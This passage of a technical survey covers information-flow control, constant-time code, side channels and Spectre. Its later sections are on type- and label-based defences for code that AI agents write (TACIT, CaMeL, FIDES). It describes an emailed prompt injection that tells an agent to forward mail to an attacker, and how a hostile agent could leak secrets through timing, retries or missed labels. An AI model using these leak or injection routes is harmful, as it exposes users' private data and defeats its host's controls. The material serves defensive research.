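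A host might limit how much information a program reveals instead of describing which information it may reveal. Clarkson and colleagues show how to do this for a deterministic program whose secret is equally likely to have any value. The program reveals at most *b* bits if no 2ᵇ + 1 runs with the same public inputs all have different public outputs. The password function has only two possible results, so a call reveals at most one bit. But an exact check of an 8-bit limit has to consider 257 runs together, which takes much more computation. The host also has to decide how many calls to allow. For a login program, the policy might fix *n* at the length of the stored password and block the account after ten failures. A program that publishes average salaries would need a different policy.

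### The information-flow proof for seL4

A host can also prove that the system underneath its programs keeps them apart. In 2013, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues did this for seL4, the microkernel whose correctness proof took about 20 person-years. The kernel separates groups of programs, called partitions, and a policy lists which partitions may send information to which others. They proved that information flows between partitions only as the policy allows.

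The team proved the property for the kernel's abstract specification, then used the existing correctness proof to extend it to the 8,830 lines of C code. They also reused many existing invariants and an earlier proof about access control. The new work took a few person-years, much less than the correctness proof.

The correctness proof allows the C code to have fewer possible behaviours than the specification, and removing behaviours can create a leak, so the proof alone wasn't enough to extend the result to the code. The abstract specification left some choices open, such as which thread runs next, and the team had to replace them with fixed rules before extending the result. Clarkson and colleagues explain that a system whose public behaviour depends only on its public inputs keeps this property when behaviours are removed. The kernel also needed a new scheduler that gives each partition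 fixed periods of time, so that one partition's activity doesn't affect when another runs.

The theorem assumes that the compiler, the assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware are correct. It also restricts how the system is set up. For example, devices may not write directly to memory, and partitions may not share certain kernel objects. The proof does not cover timing leaks, such as those through the processor's cache.

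The proof covers every program that runs on the kernel, so the host can keep a program away from another partition's secrets without examining its code. This is enough for a program that doesn't need the secret. But a password checker needs both the stored password and a way to return its answer, so the policy has to permit a path from its partition to the login program. The theorem doesn't limit what the checker sends along that path, so it could send the password itself.

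## Can freedom from timing leaks be certified?

The password function satisfies the declassification policy because its result reveals only whether the guess is correct. But its running time reveals more, because the loop exits at the first mismatch. A guess with the correct first byte takes at least one more pass through the loop than a guess with a wrong first byte.

Fixing *n* at the length of the stored password stops an attacker from testing one byte at a time, but timing makes this possible again. Suppose the password has 8 bytes. The attacker tries different first bytes until a call takes longer, then moves on to the second. The last byte needs no timing, because the function returns 1 when it is right. The whole password takes at most 8 × 256 = 2,048 guesses, instead of up to 256⁸ (about 18 billion billion). Measurements are noisy, so the attacker may have to repeat each guess many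 times. *Specification and Verification of Side Channel Declassification* (Svenningsson and Sands, 2009) cites a timing attack that Brumley and Boneh carried out across a network against an encryption library common in web servers.

People often confuse timing leaks in benign programs, like the one in the password function, with two other problems. A malicious program may exploit the processor's predictions about what to execute next to read another program's secrets. If it already holds a secret, it may also vary its own timing to signal that secret to an accomplice. A checker can do a lot about leaks in benign programs, but protection against malicious ones has to come mostly from the hardware, the operating system and the way the host runs them.

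### Rewriting the loop

The usual remedy is constant-time code, whose branches and memory addresses do not depend on secrets. The password function can be rewritten like this:

```c
int check(const unsigned char *guess,
          const unsigned char *password, int n)
{
    unsigned char diff = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
        diff |= guess[i] ^ password[i];
    return diff == 0;
}
```

The operator `^` gives zero only if the two bytes are equal, and `|=` collects every nonzero bit in `diff`, so `diff` ends up zero only if all the bytes matched. The loop always makes *n* passes, wherever the first mismatch is.

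Despite the name, constant-time code may take longer on some inputs than on others. This function is slower for a larger *n*, which is harmless because *n* is public.

### What an observer can see

The exact running time of a program depends on the processor, so a proof about it would apply to only one machine. Researchers instead use a leakage model, which lists what an observer learns from each step of a run. Almeida, Barbosa and colleagues (2016), in *Verifying Constant-Time Implementations*, describe three kinds of observation:

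| What the observer sees | Why it affects timing | Example of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Which way each branch goes | different instructions take different times | leaving a loop at the first wrong byte |
| The address of each memory access | recently used data is in the processor's cache, which is faster | looking up a table entry whose position is secret |
| The size of the numbers in certain operations | on some processors, division takes longer for larger numbers | dividing a secret number |

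Write *L*(*r*) for the list of everything the observer sees during a run *r*. A program is constant-time if, for any two runs *r* and *r*′ with the same public inputs and the same public outputs:

*L*(*r*) = *L*(*r*′)

This is a form of noninterference in which the list of observations replaces the output. The condition about public outputs makes an exception for information that the result will reveal anyway. The password function needs this exception if its caller branches on the result, for example to display an error message.

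With the guess `azzz`, the original function returns 0 whether the password is `abcd` or `wxyz`. But it makes two passes for `abcd` and one for `wxyz`, so it violates the condition. The rewritten function makes four passes in both cases.

Removing branches that depend on secrets does not always prevent timing leaks. Almeida and colleagues give the example of a function that copies part of an array from a secret starting position. A version without secret branches goes through the whole array, writing to the first place in the output until it reaches the starting position, then moving on to the second. Anyone who sees the addresses can tell when the writes begin to move, which reveals the starting position. To hide it, the function has to consider every array element for every place in the output, so copying 100 elements from an array of 1,000 takes about 100,000 steps instead of about 1,000.

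A programmer may decide that eliminating a timing leak entirely is too burdensome and accept a small one. Svenningsson and Sands let the policy include a short program that computes what may leak through timing. Their example is an encryption routine that may reveal how many bits of its key are 1. If two keys have the same number of 1s, the routine must take the same branches for both. For a random 256-bit key, the number of 1s carries about 5 bits of information on average.

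### Checking with secret types

*CT-Wasm* adds the types `s32` and `s64` for secret integers to WebAssembly. A program can turn a public number into a secret one whenever it likes, but the checker restricts what it may do with secrets:

- A secret may not decide a branch, the number of passes through a loop or the target of an indirect call.
- A secret may not be used as a memory address.
- Each memory is either entirely public or entirely secret, so the checker knows whether a loaded value is secret without knowing its address.
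- Only functions marked as trusted may declassify a secret, and an untrusted function may not call a trusted one.

The type system for noninterference lets a program branch on a secret if the branches change only secret variables. CT-Wasm forbids branching on secrets. This excludes more programs but makes the check simpler, because the checker never has to track where a secret branch ends. A program can instead choose between two values with a special `select` instruction, which evaluates both and keeps one.

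The rewritten password function can pass the check as untrusted code if it returns its result as a secret number. The host's trusted code then reduces the result to one bit and declassifies it. Even a hostile version of the function can reveal at most one bit per call through this result.

Watt and his colleagues proved in Isabelle that every untrusted function the checker accepts is constant-time under a model with all three kinds of observation. They also built the checker into V8 and converted several cryptographic programs, including TweetNaCl, a small encryption library. All the basic algorithms passed the checker as untrusted code. The whole library needed one declassification, in a function that stops early if a message is forged.

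The check is fast. Validating TweetNaCl took 0.27 milliseconds, compared with 0.14 for the ordinary WebAssembly version in the same engine. The programs ran less than 1% slower on average. TweetNaCl's file grew by about 85%, mainly because the library needed separate copies of some functions for public and secret data. Three smaller programs grew by 15% on average.

The researchers also took 45 million timing measurements for each program they tested and found no sign that the running time depended on the secret. But an early version of the JavaScript code that called one of the programs did leak. It passed the key as 32-bit integers, which JavaScript probably stores differently depending on how large their values are. The type checker could not have found this leak, because it examines only the WebAssembly module.

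### Checking with two copies

Almeida and colleagues built ct-verif, a tool that accepts a wider range of programs. It uses self-composition, but the order in which the two copies run is no longer a problem. They can always run in lockstep, because if they take different branches, the program has already violated the property.

The tool inserts an assertion before every branch that both copies will take the same branch, and before every memory access that both will use the same address. An automatic solver then tries to prove that no assertion can fail. For the rewritten password loop, the proof requires only that *i*, *n* and the two starting addresses each have the same value in both copies. `diff` may differ between the copies, since no branch or address inside the loop depends on it.

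If a branch depends on a secret that the public output will reveal, the programmer can mark the branch as harmless. The tool then lets the copies of the program take different paths at that branch and checks that their observations match whenever their outputs match.

| Program | Time to verify |
|---|---|
| TEA, a simple cipher | 0.5 seconds |
| SHA-512, main step | 4 seconds |
| OpenSSL's decryption of web traffic, without the parts in assembly language | 19 seconds |
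| A second implementation of the same task, including those parts | 93 seconds |
| Curve25519, an algorithm for agreeing on keys | 457 seconds |

Preparing the combined program took up to another 40 seconds. The tool usually found the loop invariants by itself because they only state that certain variables are equal in both copies. One mathematical function needed an invariant written by hand.

This is much slower than type checking, but it works on existing C code, and programmers need to label only the public inputs and outputs. *Towards Efficient Verification of Constant-Time Cryptographic Implementations* (2024) still described ct-verif as the only publicly available tool of its kind in active use.

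### How compilers bring the leaks back

A compiler must preserve a program's results but can normally change its timing. In *Breaking Bad*, Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024) studied how this affects eight cryptographic libraries. They compiled the libraries with many versions of GCC and LLVM, for six processor families and at several optimisation levels. They then ran the compiled programs with different keys and compared the branches taken and memory addresses accessed.

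Of 5,716 binaries, 7.5% had at least one branch that depended on a secret and 6.4% had at least one memory access that did, even though the source code appeared safe. The leaks affected five of the eight libraries, including HACL*, whose developers had formally verified that its source code had no such leaks.

The problem in HACL* came from a line that chooses between two secret values, which looks roughly like this:

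```c
r = (x & mask) | (y & ~mask);
```

The bits of `mask` are all 1 or all 0, depending on a secret. LLVM detected that the line makes a choice and replaced it with an internal `select` instruction. For RISC-V and 32-bit x86 processors, some versions then translated this instruction into a branch. For two other processor families, they translated it into code that loads the result from an address that depends on the secret.

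This is a serious problem for ct-verif, which checks LLVM's code after optimisation but before it is translated into machine instructions. Almeida and colleagues argued that this translation generally preserves the branches. The new branch in HACL* appeared at that stage, so a checker that treats `select` as an ordinary operation would miss it. V8 had a similar fault, and CT-Wasm's developers had to give V8 a separate translation for secret choices.

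The study found fewer leaks on the most common processors and with older compilers. Turning off optimisation reduced the number of leaks but did not eliminate them. The figures show how often secrets affect branches or addresses, not how often an attacker could recover a key. They are also incomplete, because each test used only eight runs.

*Fun with flags* (Geimer and Maurice, 2025) investigates which optimisations cause the leaks and how developers can disable them without modifying the compiler. Another approach is to tell the compiler which operations must stay constant-time. *Introducing constant-time support for LLVM to protect cryptographic code* (Trail of Bits, 2025) proposes a special form of `select` that LLVM would have to keep constant-time through every stage. The proposal was still being tested in May. In a report on LLVM's *Add __builtin_ct_select for constant-time selection*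 (2026), more than 88,000 tests passed and only the test for the new operation failed.

### Hardened compilers and checks on binaries

A verified compiler can offer a stronger guarantee. Barthe, Blazy and colleagues proved in 2019 that a modified version of CompCert preserves the constant-time property. *FreeSBee* (Ganz, Knothe and colleagues, 2026) builds on this with a version that also removes leaks from ordinary C code. The programmer marks the secrets, and an analysis tool finds the function parameters and global variables that may depend on them. The compiler then replaces each branch that depends on a secret with code that computes both sides and keeps the right result. If a loop can exit early because of a secret, as the original password loop does, the compiler removes the exit and adds a flag that records whether the loop would still be running.

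They tested the compiler on an electronic door opener that decrypts messages with AES, a standard cipher. Its multiplication routine returned early if a secret number was zero. The table gives their estimates of the shortest and longest decryption times under the simplest of their six processor models.

| Version | Time in thousands of processor cycles |
|---|---|
| original | 64 to 106 |
| without secret branches | 200 |
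| also without secret-dependent cache use | 1,078 |

Running time on a real processor still depended somewhat on the secret after the compiler removed the branches, probably because the routine looks up table entries at secret positions. The researchers changed the source code so that each lookup reads from every part of the table. Their statistical test then found no leak, but the estimated decryption time was more than five times what it had been with only the secret branches removed. Even this version may leak on a processor whose multiplication time depends on the numbers being multiplied.

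A host that receives finished machine code cannot choose the compiler, so it has to check the binary. *Do Compilers Break Constant-time Guarantees?* (2025) presents an automatic tool that tests binaries from six compilers. The study also found secret-dependent behaviour in 9 of the 10 reference implementations from a competition for lightweight ciphers. Although testing can reveal leaks, it can't certify that a binary has none.

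*Decompiling for Constant-Time Analysis*, by Arranz-Olmos, Barthe and colleagues, examines another approach, translating machine code back into a higher-level language and running existing checkers on the result. This is sound only if the translation never removes a leak. A decompiler that turns a branch on a secret into a `select`, the reverse of what LLVM did to HACL*, would make an unsafe program look safe.

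### Reading a neighbour's memory

Constant-time programming protects the secrets a program handles, but it does not stop another program from reading them with a Spectre attack, which exploits speculative execution.

Suppose a WebAssembly program tries to read a byte outside its memory. The machine code compares the address with the length of the memory, but the length may take a while to arrive. Meanwhile, the processor predicts that the check will pass, as it has every time before, and loads the byte. It may also use the byte to compute the address of a second load. When the length arrives, the processor discards the results, but the data fetched by the second load stays in the cache. The program can then time its own memory accesses, work out which data is in the cache and infer the forbidden byte.

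Neither CT-Wasm's leakage model nor WebAssembly's soundness theorem covers these discarded instructions. Masking an address, as software fault isolation does, protects better against this attack than a bounds test because it doesn't depend on a prediction. But the processor also predicts jump targets, and a wrong prediction can make it skip the mask or run the host's own code.

McIlroy, Sevcik and colleagues, who worked on V8 at Google, found in *Spectre is here to stay* (2019) that untrusted code on existing processors can read all the memory in its address space, whatever the rules of its language. They knew of no software defence that covered every variant. Making clocks less precise did not solve the problem, because an attacker can repeat or amplify the timing difference until even an imprecise clock detects it.

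Browsers have responded mainly by moving secrets into separate processes. Chrome gives each website its own process, so a hostile page has no other site's data in its address space. Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov reported in *Site Isolation* (2019) that this increased memory use by 9% to 13%. Using separate processes also brings back the slow communication that software fault isolation was designed to avoid. It also relies on the processor and operating system to keep processes isolated during speculation, which some processors have failed to do.

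Swivel, a compiler that Narayan, Disselkoen and colleagues presented in 2021, tries to keep WebAssembly programs safe within one process. It divides the code into short blocks and masks each memory access within its own block, so a jump to the start of the wrong block cannot skip the mask. Versions that randomise code layout to make attacks unlikely slowed programs by at most 10.3%. Versions designed to rule the attacks out slowed programs by 3.3% to 240.2%, depending on the program and hardware.

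A more general solution is for processor makers to state what their products can leak. Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues proposed such statements, called contracts, in *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation* (2021). A checker could use the contract as its leakage model, and the manufacturer would have to ensure that the processor leaks nothing more. If the contract permits little leakage, the processor may have to delay some instructions until it has confirmed that they are needed, which makes it slower. If the contract permits more, software needs its own protections. Intel already makes a much narrower promise by publishing a list of instructions whose timing does not depend on their operands.

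Speculation also makes trusted code harder to protect. In *Preservation of Speculative Constant-Time by Compilation* (2025), Arranz Olmos, Barthe and colleagues gave examples of programs that are safe under speculation as written but lose that safety when compiled. One of the compilers was Jasmin, which is formally verified and designed for cryptography. They also proved that a simplified compiler preserves the property, so the problem can be solved, though not yet for ordinary compilers.

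### Signalling on purpose

A hostile program that has legitimate access to a secret doesn't need speculative execution to leak it. In Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), a customer gives confidential data to a service program that someone else wrote, and wants to be sure the program passes none of it on. The host can block files and messages, but the program can still affect the computer in ways that others can detect. For example, it can compute intensively for one second to send a 1 and do nothing for one second to send a 0. An accomplice with a program on the same machine can read the message by measuring how fast that program runs.

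Lampson called such paths covert channels because, as Svenningsson and Sands explain, nobody intended them for communication. He was concerned with users who shared a mainframe, but programs on a cloud server share a processor in much the same way.

A constant-time check can prevent timing leaks, even deliberate ones, in a narrow set of cases. CT-Wasm's threat model allows for an attacker who may have written the untrusted functions. If the host marks all the confidential data as secret, an accepted function cannot make its branches or memory addresses depend on that data. This is practical for a cipher, which performs the same steps whatever the message contains. But a spreadsheet, a search engine or a compiler has to branch on the data it receives, so the checker would reject it if that data were marked secret. Most constant-time tools also rely on the programmer to mark what is secret,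 and they cover only the leaks in their model.

For other programs, the host can try to prevent the accomplice from measuring time. It can withhold the clock, but two threads that share memory can make their own if one counts while the other works. The host therefore also has to withhold threads with shared memory and messages that arrive at regular intervals.

Deterministic execution goes further by preventing a program from receiving signals sent through the machine's workload. The program's results depend only on its inputs, so it computes the same thing whether the machine is busy or idle. WebAssembly is well suited to this because CT-Wasm's model leaves only three relevant choices open: whether a request for more memory succeeds, how a trap ends the program, and what the host's functions do. A host that fixes these choices and provides no clock can make the program deterministic.

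This prevents a program from receiving a timing signal but not from sending one. Someone outside the sandbox can still time the program's answers with an ordinary watch. If a job takes up to 64 seconds and the host releases answers only on whole seconds, the program can send 6 bits with each answer by choosing among 64 moments. The host can close this channel by releasing every answer after exactly 64 seconds, but then even the shortest job takes 64 seconds.

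The same difficulty applies to every resource that programs share, including the cache, the memory, the disk and the network. To close all these channels, the host has to find each one and reserve a fixed share of the resource for each program, whether the program uses it or not. Lampson expected this to be expensive and suggested limiting the rate of leakage as a cheaper alternative for customers who can accept some. The US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985) took this approach, treating more than 100 bits per second as a high rate and less than 1 bit per second as acceptable in most settings.

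How low the leak rate must be depends on the size of the secret. At 1 bit per second, a gigabyte of data takes about 250 years to leak, but a 256-bit key takes just over four minutes. To stretch that to a year, the host would have to limit the program to one bit every 34 hours. It may be easier to replace the key often. If the host issues a new, unrelated key every two minutes, the program can leak at most 120 bits of each key before it expires, and an accomplice still has to guess the other 136.

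## Can information flow be checked in code that an AI agent writes?

An AI agent uses a language model to carry out tasks with tools, such as functions that read email, open files or send money. Many agents write short programs that call these tools. The host runs each program and returns the result to the model, which writes the next one. Some tools return private data, so the host needs to control where a program sends it.

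Private data can leak even if the model isn't malicious. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to summarise recent emails and send the summary to a manager. One email contains an instruction to send the top email in the mailbox to an attacker. This is a prompt injection, an attack that succeeds if the model follows instructions in text it was only supposed to read. A sandbox doesn't prevent the leak, because the task requires permission to read the mailbox and send email.

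### Capabilities in types

A capability is an unforgeable value that a program must hold in order to use a resource. For example, a program might need a file handle to write to a file, so knowing the file's name is not enough. Scala 3, a general-purpose programming language, has an experimental feature that records capabilities in types. If `out` is a capability for writing to a file, the compiler distinguishes these functions:

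| Type | What the function can use |
|---|---|
| `String -> Boolean` | no capabilities |
| `String ->{out} Boolean` | only `out` |
| `String => Boolean` | any capability |

The first kind of function is called pure. If every outside effect requires a capability, a pure function can only compute a result. It can't write to a file, send a message or change a variable outside itself.

In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use this feature in a system called TACIT. The agent submits Scala code to a server, which compiles it and runs it only if it passes the type check.

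### A password that the agent can't read

In TACIT, the host marks certain files as classified. A program that reads one gets the contents in a wrapper called `Classified`. The wrapper's `map` method applies a function to the contents and puts the result in a new wrapper, but it accepts only pure functions. Leaving out the request for file access, an agent can compare a guess with a stored password like this:

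```scala
val password = readClassified("password.txt")
val correct = password.map(p => p == guess)
```

The compiler accepts this because the function has type `String -> Boolean`. A hostile agent might add a line that copies the password to a file:

```scala
val correct = password.map { p =>
  out.write(p)
  p == guess
}
```

This function has type `String ->{out} Boolean`, so the compiler rejects the program before any of it runs.

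The result of the comparison also stays in a wrapper. If the agent prints `correct`, it sees only `Classified(****)`, while the user sees the answer through a separate output. Opening the wrapper requires a capability that the agent doesn't have. This is stricter than the password function's declassification policy, which released one bit to the caller.

Some tasks, such as summarising a contract, require a model to read private text. The agent can send the wrapped text to a second model, which the host trusts and which has no tools. The summary comes back wrapped, so the agent can save it to a classified file or show it to the user without reading it.

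### Keeping a handle inside its block

An agent gets access to files only within a block of code. The following program tries to keep that access for later:

```scala
val later = requestFileSystem("/data") { fs =>
  () => fs.access("notes.txt").read()
}
later()
```

The block returns a function that would read a file after the block has ended. The function uses `fs`, so its type must mention `fs`. But `fs` exists only inside the block, and the type of the block's result cannot refer to it, so the compiler rejects the program. Hiding `fs` in a list or an outside variable fails for the same reason.

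A function passed to `map` can't request file access, because the request itself requires a capability. The library still has to check at run time that each path lies inside `/data`, because a program can compute paths.

An agent could get around these rules with features that ordinary Scala provides for experts. TACIT therefore compiles the agent's code in a safe mode that forbids:

- type casts and pattern matches that the compiler can't check;
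- annotations and library features that turn off checks;
- reflection, which lets a program inspect and use its own parts at run time;
- global objects and functions that are not themselves safe, including the usual print functions.

Safe mode allows exceptions, because errors such as division by zero can happen almost anywhere. TACIT catches them and turns them into ordinary values, which it can wrap if they might contain private data.

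The trusted base includes the compiler, the runtime, the second model and a library of about 1,000 lines. Library programmers can also mark a module as safe when the compiler can't confirm that it is. The basic type system has machine-checked proofs of soundness, but Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that safe mode still needs a soundness proof.

### Testing for leaks

To test TACIT, Odersky and colleagues created a software project with a directory of secrets, such as passwords and API keys. They combined 12 ordinary tasks with 10 prompt injections, making 120 trials. In another 11 trials, the user asked for secrets directly or posed as someone entitled to them. They ran all 131 trials on two models, with and without the wrapper on each. The table shows the share of trials in which no secret appeared in the agent's output.

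| Model and trials | With wrapper | Without wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, injections | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, malicious requests | 100% | 81.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, all trials | 100% | 98.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5, injections | 100% | 97.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5, malicious requests | 100% | 27.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5, all trials | 100% | 91.6% |

Both models completed more ordinary tasks with the wrapper than without it. Sonnet's completion rate rose from 83.3% to 99.2%, and MiniMax's from 88.3% to 90.0%. Without the wrapper, Sonnet often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an injection.

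The researchers built this benchmark around the property that their type system enforces, so a perfect score mainly shows that these attacks exposed no flaw in the implementation. They also checked for secrets only in the agent's output, so they would have missed a leak through timing.

They also used AgentDojo, an existing benchmark that simulates an office, a bank, a travel service and the messaging program Slack. The benchmark counted one of 1,926 injections as successful. In that case, the agent booked the right hotel but quoted a review in which the attacker recommended another. The agent's instructions for this test mention side effects inside functions given to `map`, which suggests that TACIT didn't track every tool as a capability. If so, the low success rate may be due more to hiding the injected text from the agent than to the rule about pure functions.

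### What typed code costs

Two further benchmarks compared Scala programs with ordinary tool calls. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with Scala. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems, MiniMax solved 41.7% with Scala and 43.3% without, a difference of about five problems.

The customer service tools returned ordinary data without wrappers, so those scores measure the effect of writing typed code, not of keeping data secret. The compiler usually took less than a second. Agents had to resubmit between 0.32% and 7.93% of their programs for τ²-bench, usually only once or twice.

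### What TACIT doesn't prevent

Odersky and colleagues list three limits of TACIT. First, the type system doesn't make the agent's answers correct, so an agent can obey every rule and still cancel the wrong flight. Second, if the host lets the agent run an outside command, Scala's types don't restrict what that command does, so Odersky and colleagues recommend allowing only specific safe commands and adding a sandbox. Third, TACIT doesn't stop leaks through timing or termination.

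A function passed to `map` can run longer when one bit of a secret is 1. This requires no capability, so the compiler accepts it. Odersky and colleagues describe this as a leak of a single bit, but an agent that can submit a series of programs could leak every bit this way.

### Labelling data while the program runs

CaMeL and FIDES, both from 2025, attach labels to data at run time. They are designed mainly to protect an honest agent from hostile data, while TACIT also assumes the model itself may be hostile.

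Debenedetti and colleagues developed CaMeL, and *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains how it works. A planning model reads the user's request, but not the untrusted data, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. A second model reads the data but can't call tools, so an instruction hidden in an email can't change the program. The email could still cause the second model to extract the wrong address. CaMeL's interpreter therefore labels each value with its sources and permitted readers, and checks a policy before every tool call. Debenedetti and colleagues call these labels capabilities, but they describe data and don't give a program access to anything.

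FIDES, by Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, lets the model choose each step after seeing earlier results. It labels data by whether it is trusted and who may read it. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document, and Ben, Cara and Dan may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a text based on both. A policy can require that a payment depend only on trusted data, or that a message go only to people allowed to read its contents.

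Nobody can reliably tell which part of a model's input influenced its answer, so FIDES gives the answer the combined label of everything in the conversation. On its own, this rule would stop an agent that has read one untrusted email from making a payment that requires trusted data. FIDES avoids this by storing the email in a variable and showing the model only the variable's name. To forward the email, the model can pass that name to the sending tool.

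Other tasks depend on what the email contains. Suppose the agent should create a calendar event only if the email asks for a meeting. A second model can read the email and answer yes or no. The host's policy may allow the agent to act on that answer, because a one-bit answer leaves little room for a hidden instruction.

### How many tasks agents still complete

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and compared it with an ordinary agent. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

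| Setting | Ordinary agent, no policy | Ordinary agent with policy | FIDES with policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Bank | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Averaged over the four settings, task completion was 84% without a policy. With a policy, it fell to 42% for the ordinary agent and 50% for FIDES. The policies stopped every attack that the researchers considered genuine, whereas 152 attacks succeeded against the unprotected agent. Some of the lost tasks are meant to be blocked, such as reading a file and carrying out a bank transaction it describes. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES's advantage over the ordinary agent with a policy grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

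CaMeL's policies also reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks and found that turning on the policy checks halved the number completed. *AutoDojo* (2026), a separate benchmark, appears to show a similar loss for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 63.2% without a defence to 28.1% with CaMeL. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that the loss will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

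Odersky and colleagues compared TACIT's AgentDojo results with those published for CaMeL:

| Setting | Gemini 2.5 Pro, CaMeL | Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT | o4-mini-high, CaMeL | o4-mini-high, TACIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 52.8% | 56.9% | 62.5% | 59.0% |
| Office | 53.8% | 50.5% | 81.4% | 52.9% |
| Slack | 48.6% | 40.0% | 68.6% | 47.6% |
| Travel | 1.4% | 64.3% | 74.3% | 68.6% |

The paper calls the results comparable, but CaMeL completed more tasks in six of the eight comparisons. With o4-mini-high, it led by 28.5 percentage points on office tasks and 21 on Slack tasks.

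### How a label can miss a leak

Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL can fail to label a secret when a program doesn't take a branch. The following program, based on their example, emails an attacker if a customer's balance is high:

```python
rich = True
tmp = True
if account.balance > threshold:
    tmp = False
if tmp:
    rich = False
if rich:
    send_email(attacker, "rich!")
```

| | High balance | Low balance |
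|---|---|---|
| First `if` | sets `tmp` to false and labels it secret | skipped, so `tmp` stays true and public |
| Second `if` | skipped, so `rich` stays true and public | sets `rich` to false, still public |
| Email | sent | not sent |

The email reveals the balance because `rich` never gets a secret label. A type system for noninterference would examine both branches, require `tmp` and then `rich` to be secret in every run, and reject the email. TACIT prevents the leak by letting the program test a wrapped balance only inside a pure function, which can't change `tmp`.

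CaMeL also runs its interpreter inside a retry loop that doesn't track labels. Whether a policy blocks an attempt may reveal one bit of a secret, and Garby and colleagues explain that repeated attempts can reveal all of it. Both leaks require a harmful program, so they matter most if an attacker can influence the planning model or the model itself is hostile.

FIDES doesn't guarantee noninterference either. It guarantees explicit secrecy, which covers direct copying of secret data but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of tools. Costa and colleagues chose this guarantee because noninterference would essentially forbid an agent from writing anything public after reading a secret. Garby and colleagues consider the choice defensible but object that it makes harmless exceptions hard to distinguish from real leaks. They make the same objection to FIDES's option of letting yes-or-no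 answers through, which Costa and colleagues didn't use in their tests.

CaMeL's guarantee also depends on the policies for individual tools. *SPA* (2026) points out that someone has to write each policy correctly and completely, whereas a single rule about labels can cover the whole system.

Odersky and colleagues criticise CaMeL for forbidding programs to define their own functions and for losing labels when data enters the model's conversation as ordinary text. FIDES keeps the labels at run time by labelling the whole conversation, but the label then spreads to everything the model writes afterwards, unless the data stays in a variable. TACIT avoids both labelling problems for classified data by never showing the data to the agent, so the agent can't use it to decide what to do next.

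### Newer designs

Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language, LLMbda, to address the leaks they found. It labels both values and conversations. If a program branches on a secret and then tries to add something to a public conversation, the interpreter stops it. They proved in Lean that every program in the language satisfies noninterference, including code that a model writes during the run. The guarantee is termination-insensitive, so whether the program stops can still reveal information about a secret. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, their agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL without policy checks, and 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded.

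Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, have agents write Haskell, a language whose types record a program's effects. In one example, an agent compiles a bibliography and may save only entries from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The function that saves an entry accepts only a special type, and the agent can get a value of that type only by fetching it from DBLP. The agent can sort and filter the entries, but the compiler rejects any program that tries to save an invented one. An agent can also start other agents, which must obey the same policy or a stricter one. Zhou and colleagues report higher completion rates than CaMeL's on the AgentDojo benchmark.

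Several other systems check an agent's code before running it. In *LACUNA* (2026), a programmer leaves a gap in a Scala program and specifies the type of value it needs. The model fills the gap at run time, and the compiler checks the new code with the variables available at that point. *ETAS* (2026) describes a language whose types specify which operations an agent may request and in what order. Its proofs include preservation and progress, the two properties that Watt proved for WebAssembly, but they assume that every operation goes through the checked interfaces.

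## Which of these properties help to contain code written by an AI?

Code from an AI system can be harmful for several reasons. The system may have made a mistake. *Vision Paper* (Kamran, Devanbu and Stanford, 2024) shows a function, completed in 2023 by the programming assistant GitHub Copilot, that loaded a user's private key instead of the public one. The system may also have followed instructions that an attacker hid in a file. Or it may have a harmful aim of its own, and it may know how the host's checker works.

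A sound checker gives the same guarantee in all these cases because it examines the code, not the author's intentions. Designers of sandboxes for AI agents reason similarly. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) treats the agent as the adversary, whatever made it hostile. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) assumes that after a successful prompt injection, the attacker controls everything the agent does.

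An author who knows the host's tests can write a program that passes them all and misbehaves later, as the altered password function does when a guess begins with `x7q2`. Knowing how a sound checker works helps the author less, because the checker's result holds for every input. But the author can still look for flaws in the checker, as AI agents have done with WebAssembly engines, or write a harmful program that the policy allows.

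The harm a program can do also depends on how long it stays in use and how its output is used. Suppose an agent writes a script that counts the words in a document. The host runs it once in a sandbox, reads the number and deletes the script, so a mistake does little damage. A login program stays in service, and other software unlocks an account whenever the login program returns 1. A sandbox can limit what either program does to the computer, but the login program can still do harm by returning the wrong answer. A one-off script can also do harm through its output if that output is another program that the host then installs.

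### Five routes to harm

Each of the main ways in which a program can do harm calls for a different property:

| Route to harm | Example | What blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| corrupting the host | overwriting the host's memory | memory isolation |
| exhausting the host | looping forever | resource limits |
| misusing permitted calls | deleting the user's files | limits on authority |
| passing on data it was given | putting a password in a web address | information-flow control and limits on covert channels |
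| doing the wrong job when deployed | letting in anyone who types `x7q2` | functional correctness |

Memory isolation comes first because the other protections depend on it. The host stores in memory the program's fuel counter, its list of permitted files and the labels on its data. A program that can write to that memory can refill the counter, add a file to the list or relabel a secret as public. In a type-based system such as TACIT, type safety plays the same role, because a program that could turn a number into a capability could give itself access to anything.

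Isolation does little by itself. SideKernel runs an agent in a small virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, so the agent can't reach the memory of the user's Mac. But SideKernel also gives the agent the user's current folder to work on. The agent may therefore read, edit or destroy anything in that folder, which Prasakis lists as an accepted risk.

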